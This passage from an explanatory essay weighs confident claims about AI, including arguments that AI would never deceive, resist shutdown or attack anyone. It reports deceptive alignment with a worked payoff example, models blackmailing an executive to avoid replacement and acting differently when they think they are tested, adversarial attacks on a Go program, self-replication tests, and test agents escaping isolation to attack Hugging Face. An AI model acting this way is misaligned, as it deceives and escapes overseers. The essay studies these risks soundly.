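The sceptic was also more than 95% confident in this estimate. Suppose the estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong. The overall chance of AGI by 2032 then stays below 0.1% only if the chance of AGI *when the estimate is wrong* is under 2%, since $0.05\times0.02=0.001$. The sceptic gave no argument that this chance is so low.

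Other forecasters doubted that AGI would arrive soon, but not to this degree. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century, with 2047 as the median year. These forecasts are consistent with the sceptic's view that AGI by 2032 is unlikely, but they use different definitions, and none of them implies that the chance is close to zero.

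Figures like these are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. Some people took this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but the share of a panel that will choose a description can differ from the probability that the description is true. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after critics objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

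Two of the post's supporting claims have held up poorly. It said that language models had never produced a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture came the following May. It also predicted that models would not improve rapidly at agentic tasks, in which a system carries out many steps on its own. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model completes half the time, where length is how long they take a human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was at least 16 hours, though it warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure beyond that.

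The post's other reasons are stronger. Models still need far more examples than people do to learn many skills, and they still make mistakes that a competent person would not. A reader objected that an accurate description of the language models of 2025 would have sounded absurd in 2018, when hardly anybody took the method behind them seriously. The sceptic answered that progress can be fast without being enough to reach AGI, and that seven years of language models had not produced it. This is a reasonable basis for a low probability, but not for one anywhere near as low as one in a thousand.

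If AGI has not arrived by 2032, the sceptic will look right, but so will everyone who gave it a 10% chance. That single outcome would not be enough to show which forecast was better. Justifying a probability below 0.1% would require a long record of similar forecasts, almost all of them correct.

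## Dismissed AI failures and what happened to them

People rule out AI failures as confidently as they rule out AI abilities. They say that an AI system would never deceive its makers, resist being switched off or attack anybody, and their reasons usually sound like common sense. Most of these reasons make some failures less likely, but each rules out a failure completely only if a further assumption holds, and its supporters seldom state that assumption.

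### Why people expect AI systems to behave

The simplest reason for dismissing AI failures is that nobody programmed the system to misbehave. Yampolskiy lists a version of this objection to AI risk, that drives such as self-preservation don't just appear. The argument assumes that a system does only what its makers intended, which is false even of ordinary software. In the 1980s, programming errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses.

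Engineers don't write a neural network's behaviour line by line. They write a training procedure, and the behaviour comes out of the training. Nobody wrote GPT-3's method for adding three-digit numbers, yet it got most such sums right. A defender might answer that programming mistakes cause breakdowns, not organised behaviour, but whether training could also produce organised misbehaviour depends on what the training rewards, and the programmers' intentions don't settle that.

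A second reason is that AI systems have no drives. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability doesn't supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They add that even among animals, the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, are very clever and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

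The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued much the same a year earlier in *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science. He compared fearing an AI takeover to fearing that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

They are right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate. But they also assume that a system would protect itself only if it had an instinct to do so, and it might have another reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off. If the robot plans ahead and cares only about the coffee, it has a reason to stop people switching it off, even though it doesn't fear death. People can have either kind of reason to stay alive. A reader commenting on one of Jacob Steinhardt's articles contrasted a person who just loves being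 alive with one who is old, tired and sick but refuses to die before finishing a novel.

This reply shows only that an AI without a survival instinct could still resist being switched off. A robot that also cares about obeying its owner, or that never plans beyond the next step, would have no such reason to resist. The phrase "whatever goals we set" also assumes that engineers can give a system exactly the goal they intend, and that they mean well. Yampolskiy thinks the strongest answer to sceptics is that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. Zador and LeCun would partly agree, since they expect people to turn AI into weapons.

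Pinker also argued that a very capable AI would have too much sense to do what people fear. He had in mind stories in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including us. He called these stories self-refuting, because the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter yet too stupid to see what its users wanted. In his view, working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He said that a robot told to "kill the light" would take out a pistol and shoot it only in a television comedy.

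He was largely right about that kind of mistake, since today's language models usually understand what people mean by such phrases. But his argument assumes that a system that understands what we want will do it, and his own jet-plane argument gives a reason to doubt this. If being smart is different from wanting something, a system could understand our wishes perfectly and still not act on them, just as an accountant may know exactly what legislators intended and still use a tax loophole. Companies do train models to act on what users mean, but the good behaviour then depends on how well the training worked and not on intelligence alone.

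Many people fall back on the idea that we would notice a problem and switch the system off. Pinker expects engineers to test AI before they use it, as they do with other technology, and recalls that in the film *2001* an astronaut disables the rebellious computer HAL with a screwdriver. This plan is sound if the fault shows up in testing, somebody notices it in time, and they can find and stop every running copy. These conditions often hold, but they depend on the particular system and the people in charge of it, so nobody can assume them in every case. A system is also harder to switch off when a hospital or a power grid depends on it.

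### Steinhardt's third anchor

Pinker supported his case with examples from the programs of the time. One captioned a photograph of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and none had "made a move toward taking over the lab". These examples were good evidence about programs that captioned photographs and played games, but they are evidence about later systems only to the extent that those systems resemble the earlier ones.

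In 2022 Steinhardt argued that people rely too heavily on such comparisons. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* defines an "anchor" as a class of things we can use to predict what future AI will be like. Most people use present AI systems, which he considers a good starting point, but systems have often gained unplanned abilities when engineers made them bigger. Others use human beings, which helps in guessing what AI will learn to do next but can mislead people into expecting AI to think as we do. Steinhardt's third anchor is an imaginary perfect optimiser, a system that always takes whatever action best achieves its goal. The behaviour it predicts often sounds absurd because it is unlike that of present systems or people. He thinks this difference makes the third anchor useful, because it can reveal problems that the other two would miss.

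His main example, in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. Invented numbers show how this could pay. Suppose that a system's own goal earns it 1 point each time it does A and nothing when it does B, while its designers reward B. Training lasts 100 rounds, and people then use the system for 1,000 rounds. If it does A in the first round, it earns 1 point, but suppose that training then changes it so that it never does A again. If it does B throughout training and switches to A afterwards, it earns 1,000 points, though it has to wait for them. Let a point that is $t$ rounds away be worth $\gamma^t$ to the system now, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Waiting is then worth

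$$\sum_{t=100}^{1099}\gamma^t=\gamma^{100}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{1000}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma=0.999$, this comes to about 570 points, so a perfect optimiser would behave well until training ended. If $\gamma=0.9$, it comes to about 0.0003, so the system would do A at once and its designers would see the problem. The deception therefore requires a system that looks far ahead, knows it is in training, and already has a goal its designers didn't choose.

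When Steinhardt first heard this argument, he thought it "pretty crazy and implausible", because AI systems didn't work that way. He traced this reaction to the systems he knew, which were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training. Both abilities are useful for many tasks, so he expected training to produce them eventually, and he stopped giving the reaction much weight.

Steinhardt kept several other doubts about deceptive alignment, which he could support with reasons. A system that shares its designers' goal scores just as well in training as a deceptive one, so it isn't clear why training would produce the deceptive one. A system may also learn what its designers reward long before it can make long-term plans. Most agents, including people, don't maximise any fixed quantity. Deceptive alignment is also a detailed story about the future, and such stories are almost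 always wrong, so he expects something like it but different in many details. He also thinks neural networks will likely develop "drives" comparable to hunger or curiosity, which Zador and LeCun's argument gives us no reason to expect.

Steinhardt illustrates the danger of relying on present systems with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago out of layers of uranium. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 the reaction would sustain itself and, if nobody controlled it, kill everyone nearby. Someone who had only watched the first 56 layers go on might have called the pile harmless. Fermi knew better because he had a theory and kept taking measurements, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. Steinhardt thinks AI researchers have no equivalent of the theory, the measurements or the rods.

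The comparison makes a good case against judging only by what has happened so far, but it doesn't show that AI has a threshold like the 57th layer. Steinhardt admits that thought experiments have weaknesses too. They leave out most of what researchers know about neural networks, including that networks often extend what they have learned to new cases in natural ways. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a range of abilities. Someone who reasons only about perfect optimisers can also reach almost any conclusion by changing the optimiser's goal.

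In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt weights four guides to what future AI systems will be like. He gives present systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, thought experiments 2, and humans only 0.3. He thinks nobody could defend weighting present systems five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse. A reader objected that no single set of weights could be right, because future systems will resemble humans in some ways but not others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete questions are better, but thought that giving numbers brought hidden disagreements into the open.

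If an idea comes from one of his three main anchors and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he also gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. He cites no record of past cases for that figure, so it is best read as a personal estimate. Even so, this rule is a better response to a strange idea than calling the idea impossible, because it leads people to look for evidence. A thought experiment can suggest what to test for, but only tests or experience can show whether real systems behave as it describes.

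### The Go program that beginners can beat

One objection on Yampolskiy's list is that if AI is as capable as people claim, it won't make dumb mistakes. Researchers have tested something close to this with Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. Intuitively, such a program should never lose to a player whom beginners can beat.

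*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program can be trained to beat a superhuman Go AI. The researchers targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When KataGo did not search ahead, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule about when it could pass, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

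So they trained another adversary against the corrected program. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only a move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is more than it needs to beat the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

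The adversary is not good at Go. It lost to Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, according to *Human games*, a collection of the project's game records. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the adversary's strategy from its games. He then beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without further help from a computer, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also beat a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost unbeatable.

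Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Years of ordinary use and of the program playing itself had not exposed it, because they produced few of the positions where it mattered. This counts against the view that we would notice any serious fault in testing.

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding ring positions to the program's training. The original adversary then won almost no games, but it won again after more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further repairs. The first repair alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network. The table shows how well the ring trick worked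 for an adversary trained against each version.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with newly found positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
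| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

One adversary also found an unrelated trick that made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched only 512 steps.

The repairs did help. The nine-round version was much harder to beat when it searched deeply: one new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single adversary that doesn't adapt took little compute. They think training against enough varied attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. Their tests stop in May 2024, so they don't cover later versions.

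The Go results refute the general claim that a system superhuman at a task won't make mistakes a beginner could exploit. They don't show how often such mistakes happen in normal use, because the researchers used a great deal of computation to find this one. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results also aren't evidence about drives or disobedience, because KataGo was playing to win and failed.

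### Blackmail in a made-up company

Experiments on language models bear more directly on whether AI would act against its makers. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies control of email at an invented firm. In the best-known test, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

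The researchers varied the story to find out what caused this. When a model faced no threat of replacement and its goal did not conflict with the firm's, it did not blackmail anyone. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. So these models acted to avoid replacement although nobody had told them to and they had never been through natural selection. This doesn't show that they had anything like an animal's fear of death. They learned from human writing, which is full of characters who fight for survival, and they may have been continuing that kind of story.

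Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute urged caution about research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking conversations with chimpanzees, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its makers don't share. Many of these studies, they argue, rely on anecdotes and contrived set-ups, lack proper controls, and describe models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory to justify them. They accept that there may be a risk and call for more rigorous research into it.

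Anthropic's study avoids part of this criticism because it counted outcomes over many runs and had a control condition. But the set-up was contrived. The emails presented the threat and the means of blackmail together, and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that artificial tests may understate bad behaviour, whereas critics usually worry that they exaggerate it. However, the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs could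 explain part of the difference.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

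The agents attacked a real company, so nobody can dismiss the incident as a story that researchers made up. However, OpenAI had set them a hacking task, and their wrongdoing was to attack a target outside the test. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a permitted task by means their makers never allowed, but poor evidence that an AI system doing someone's accounts would start breaking into companies.

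METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they attacked a company without any urge to dominate, which means Zador, LeCun and Pinker were right that AI need not have such an urge, but wrong to find this so reassuring. People often misread the reasoning that models write down, and Summerfield and colleagues warn against describing models in terms of motives, so conclusions about the agents' aims need some care, though the break-in happened however those aims are described.

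The incident also weakens the argument from good sense, since an agent that can break into a company can presumably understand that its testers don't want it to. The incident shows, too, how much can go wrong with the plan to notice a problem and switch the system off. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably behind it, and the victim went public first. Pinker expected testing to catch dangerous behaviour before it did harm, but this harm happened during a test.

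### How often, and how bad

The break-in refutes the claim that AI systems would never attack anybody, but it doesn't show how often they would. The Hugging Face figure of 700 out of 1,200 agents (58%) isn't a reliable rate, because the agents were exchanging messages and some probably joined because others had. For estimating how often agents attack outside companies, the break-in is closer to one event than to 700, and we would also need to know how many similar tests passed without trouble.

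Rates from experiments are easy to misread as well. How often a model resorts to blackmail in real use depends on how often it meets a situation that prompts blackmail, as well as on what it does then:

$$P(\text{blackmail})=P(\text{situation arises})\times P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{situation arises}).$$

Anthropic's study estimates only the last term, and only for situations like the fictional one it tested. Suppose that such a situation arises in one task out of a million and the model resorts to blackmail in 96% of those cases. Almost no user would ever see it happen, but if companies gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would happen nearly ten times a day. A user would be right to call the failure extremely rare, even though a regulator would also be right to expect it every day.

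Pinker was mainly arguing that AI would not enslave or destroy humanity, and a lost game of Go and a break-in at one company are both far less serious than that. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and fail if any one of them does not happen. This is a fair point about any one scenario. But if a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a chance of only about 11%, which is still far too high to call it impossible.

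Yampolskiy thinks many routes lead to dangerous AI, so finding a flaw in one doesn't rule out the others. But the routes may share steps. Most require a system to stay beyond human control for a long time, for example, and strong evidence that this can't happen would count against all of those at once. Zador and LeCun wrote that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". The Hugging Face agents were not under anyone's command while they attacked, but OpenAI could still act to contain them. The incident refutes the claim that AI will never get out of control at all, but leaves open whether people could always regain control.

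People also doubt that an AI system could copy itself and keep running outside a laboratory, and the evidence so far has not shown them wrong. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. However, the researchers gave each model access to its own files on a machine that could already run it, so copying was mostly ordinary computer administration. The models did not have to pay for computers or survive attempts to remove them.

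In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an AI system would need to spread by itself. The best models did well on many of them, such as renting computers from cloud providers, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. None could complete the whole process. Later models are much more capable, so these results don't show whether present systems could do it. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that either, because breaking into a company is different from paying for computers month after month while people try to shut the system down.

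## What even a very capable AI could not do

Every real system has limits, though some people who fear AI, and some who hope for a great deal from it, imagine a future system with none. Critics have proposed limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The evidence is very strong for limits set by the laws of physics and strong for the limits chaos places on prediction. It is weaker for claims about what engineers can build, and weakest for the claim that people are already about as good at some task as anything could be.

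### What the laws of physics rule out

The total amount of energy never changes, so no AI could design a machine that keeps doing useful work without a source of energy. Nothing carries information faster than light, so a system in London cannot learn of an event in Sydney in under about 40 milliseconds, even if the signal goes straight through the Earth.

Computing also requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules.

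The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is tiny, but it rules some things out. Suppose a thief tries to open a file locked with a 256-bit key by testing every key in turn. There are $2^{256}$ keys, or about $10^{77}$. If his computer erases just one bit per key at room temperature, then however clever he is, the search needs at least $3\times10^{56}$ joules, more than the Sun gives out in $10^{22}$ years.

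But a cleverer thief might avoid this search by finding a flaw in the cipher, stealing the key or talking the owner into handing it over, none of which takes much energy. Even the limit on searching depends on the kind of computer. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle work without erasing any. A quantum computer could also find the key in far fewer steps.

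Most disputes about AI concern things that physical laws allow. People write novels, run companies and deceive each other with brains that use about 20 watts, so no law about energy prevents a physical system from doing these things.

When a physical law applies, it limits even an AI whose plans nobody can foresee. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence might refine our physics but very likely wouldn't overturn known laws. The history of physics mostly supports this. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but the two agree almost exactly where Newton's had worked.

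### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. A forecast of such a system eventually fails even if the forecaster knows the rules perfectly, because nobody can measure the starting point perfectly. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out how soon this happens on a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L=5$ cm from the others.

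Suppose the forecaster is wrong about the ball's path by a small distance $\delta$ as it approaches a disc. The ball then hits the curved edge at a slightly different point from the one she expected, where the edge faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least $\delta/R$, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball has travelled the distance $L$ to the next disc, she is wrong about its path by at least

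$$L\times\frac{2\delta}{R}=\frac{2L}{R}\,\delta=5\delta.$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If she starts with an error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is $5^{12}\times10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so she can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. If the error kept growing at this rate, it would pass a metre at the fifteenth bounce. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would delay this only until the nineteenth, because four bounces multiply an error by 625.

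Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. The exact number is less certain than the existence of a limit. He says that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of around $10^{-17}$ metres. That is ten million times finer, but it would add only ten bounces, raising the limit to about 22. Vibrating atoms and flaws in the metal would probably stop anyone well before that.

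Within this limit, a machine could still do much better than a person. Someone who knew the starting position only to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball by the fourth bounce, so a machine with atomic precision could predict three times as far ahead. This advantage would come from better instruments, though, and thinking harder about the same measurements would not help.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* extends the argument from pinball to chaotic systems in general. It is a good argument against the possibility of an AI that foresees everything, but you can sometimes get what you want from a system without being able to predict it. Heninger points out that professional pinball players are very good at a game they can't predict. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and they avoid the parts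 of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic.

Even if chaos limits what an AI can predict, the AI could choose plans that don't rely on those predictions. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong suggested asking an AI for such plans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence but denies that this would prevent it from outsmarting humanity. Neither reply shows that a reliable plan exists for any particular goal. Someone who says that an AI could never win a war because wars are chaotic needs to show that every way of winning depends on a long and detailed forecast, and someone who says that it certainly could needs to describe a way that doesn't.

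### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The weather is the best-known chaotic system, and people often say that nobody will ever forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

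In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firmer limit on prediction than the one in pinball. In his model, errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Suppose that halving the size of the smallest features forecasters can measure lets them forecast four days further ahead. The next halving adds only two days, because errors at that scale grow twice as fast, and the one after that adds one day. However many times they halve the size, the total gain never exceeds eight days.

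But Lorenz later accepted that his model was too simple to put a number on the limit. More realistic models have since given somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim report skill far beyond this with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from a starting state taken from records of past weather, compared it with what had happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill at 33 days.

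Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to choose the starting state, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. This is like filming a pinball and then working out which starting position would best reproduce its path. They call the result an existence proof of such starting states but leave open whether anyone could find one in advance.

The adjustments may also have made up for mistakes in GraphCast rather than mistakes in the weather records. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting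 state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%, but a model with that much freedom may simply be fitting one particular stretch of weather. They write that this "raises uncertainty" about whether their earlier result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought.

Nobody has yet beaten the two-week limit with a real weather forecast, and the evidence that somebody could is weaker than it looked in 2025. But the exact figure was never as well supported as the principle that some limit exists, and estimates of it have already changed. People therefore have good reason to say that no AI will ever forecast the path of a particular storm a year ahead, but less reason to say that none will ever do it 18 days ahead.

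### Drexler, Smalley and molecular assemblers

Claims about what engineers could never build are usually harder to judge, because they depend on designs that nobody has tried. A well-known example concerns *molecular assemblers*, tiny machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in 1986. Assemblers would be useful only in enormous numbers. A gram of carbon contains about $5\times10^{22}$ atoms, so a single machine placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of diamond. Drexler therefore suggested that assemblers could build copies of themselves.

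In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that molecular assemblers were impossible. He thought an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would push reactive molecules together, and ordinary chemical reactions would join them, much as ribosomes in living cells build proteins. Smalley answered in 2003 that the chemistry of living cells needs water, and that machines working in water could not make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water.

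Ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions and build precise structures, and living cells copy themselves. So Smalley would have been wrong to deny that any molecular machine could do these things. But ribosomes don't show that a machine working without water could build diamond, just as birds don't show that an aircraft could fly to the Moon. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing could become. This verdict was fair, and it didn't support near-certainty on either side.

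The dispute matters for AI because some people expect a superintelligence to invent this technology quickly. Yudkowsky has described an AI that orders custom-made proteins by post and uses them to build microscopic diamond machines that kill everyone. In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the research on building with diamond. He found plenty of theory and simulation but no working devices, and doubted that an AI could build them without a long programme of experiments. Van Inwagen's demand for detail is reasonable here, because the steps missing from the story are the ones chemists don't know how to do. Even so, titotal's review is evidence about how far people have got and how hard the next steps look, and it can't show that the machines are impossible.

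### How much an AI could learn without experiments

In another post from 2023, titotal argued that even a superintelligence could not replace experiments with calculation. The equations of quantum mechanics govern almost all of chemistry, but the work needed to solve them exactly grows very fast with the number of particles. In general, describing $n$ interacting particles that each have two possible states takes $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

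Scientists therefore use approximations, which can be badly wrong. One popular method puts the band gap of silicon, which determines how it conducts electricity, at about half its measured value. Researchers know this because they have measured silicon. For a new material, they need either a measurement or a method they have already tested on similar materials.

This is a good argument against an AI that designs everything perfectly from first principles, but an AI may not need to solve the equations exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins from patterns in known structures. But AlphaFold also supports titotal's point about experiments, since it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. An AI that could run its own experiments, or pay people to run them, would escape this limit, but would still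 have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

Data can also be too poor to answer a question, however intelligent the reader. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 2 cm in that time. At the Earth's surface, the effects that distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's are less than one part in a billion, so over 2 cm they come to less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would be considering the theory, and a powerful enough mind might well list it among many others. But the three frames would give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

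### Forecasting at the human limit

Some people place the limit close to what humans can already do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They said this was particularly true of teams, and especially of people with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

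Their reason was that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning chance that nobody can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. The idea is sound. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%, and its average squared error is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. A forecast of 60% averages 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better.

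However, a forecaster who knows more may be able to reduce error that another forecaster cannot. If someone finds information that justifies a forecast of 95%, the average error falls to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore needed evidence that trained people already use nearly all the useful information. Past experience suggests caution about this. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, so at least some of the regular forecasters' error was reducible.

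AI forecasters have since improved quickly. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own questions. In September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

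These results do not refute the prediction. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, explains that drawing level meant the scores were statistically indistinguishable. It also compares the tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. The Metaculus questions covered many subjects besides geopolitics, and the entrants were not teams of trained forecasters with tools of their own. If people are close to the limit, AI systems should catch up and then stop improving, so a draw in 2026 is equally consistent with that view and with the view that AI will soon be far ahead.

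The way AI systems caught up does count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They thought that speed, which gives machines their advantage in chess, was irrelevant in most other areas. But Telling the Future describes speed as AI's main advantage in forecasting. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take the author a week, such as reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board. It can therefore look up facts that people with less time have to guess.

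AI forecasters may still be worse than people at some kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

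### Persuading people against their own interest

The evidence on persuasion is better, but it is about a different claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations, most of them attempts to change someone's opinion on a question of British policy. Compared with a chat about something else, randomly chosen people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more on a 100-point scale, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions by 8.3 points more, and AI by about 13 points more.

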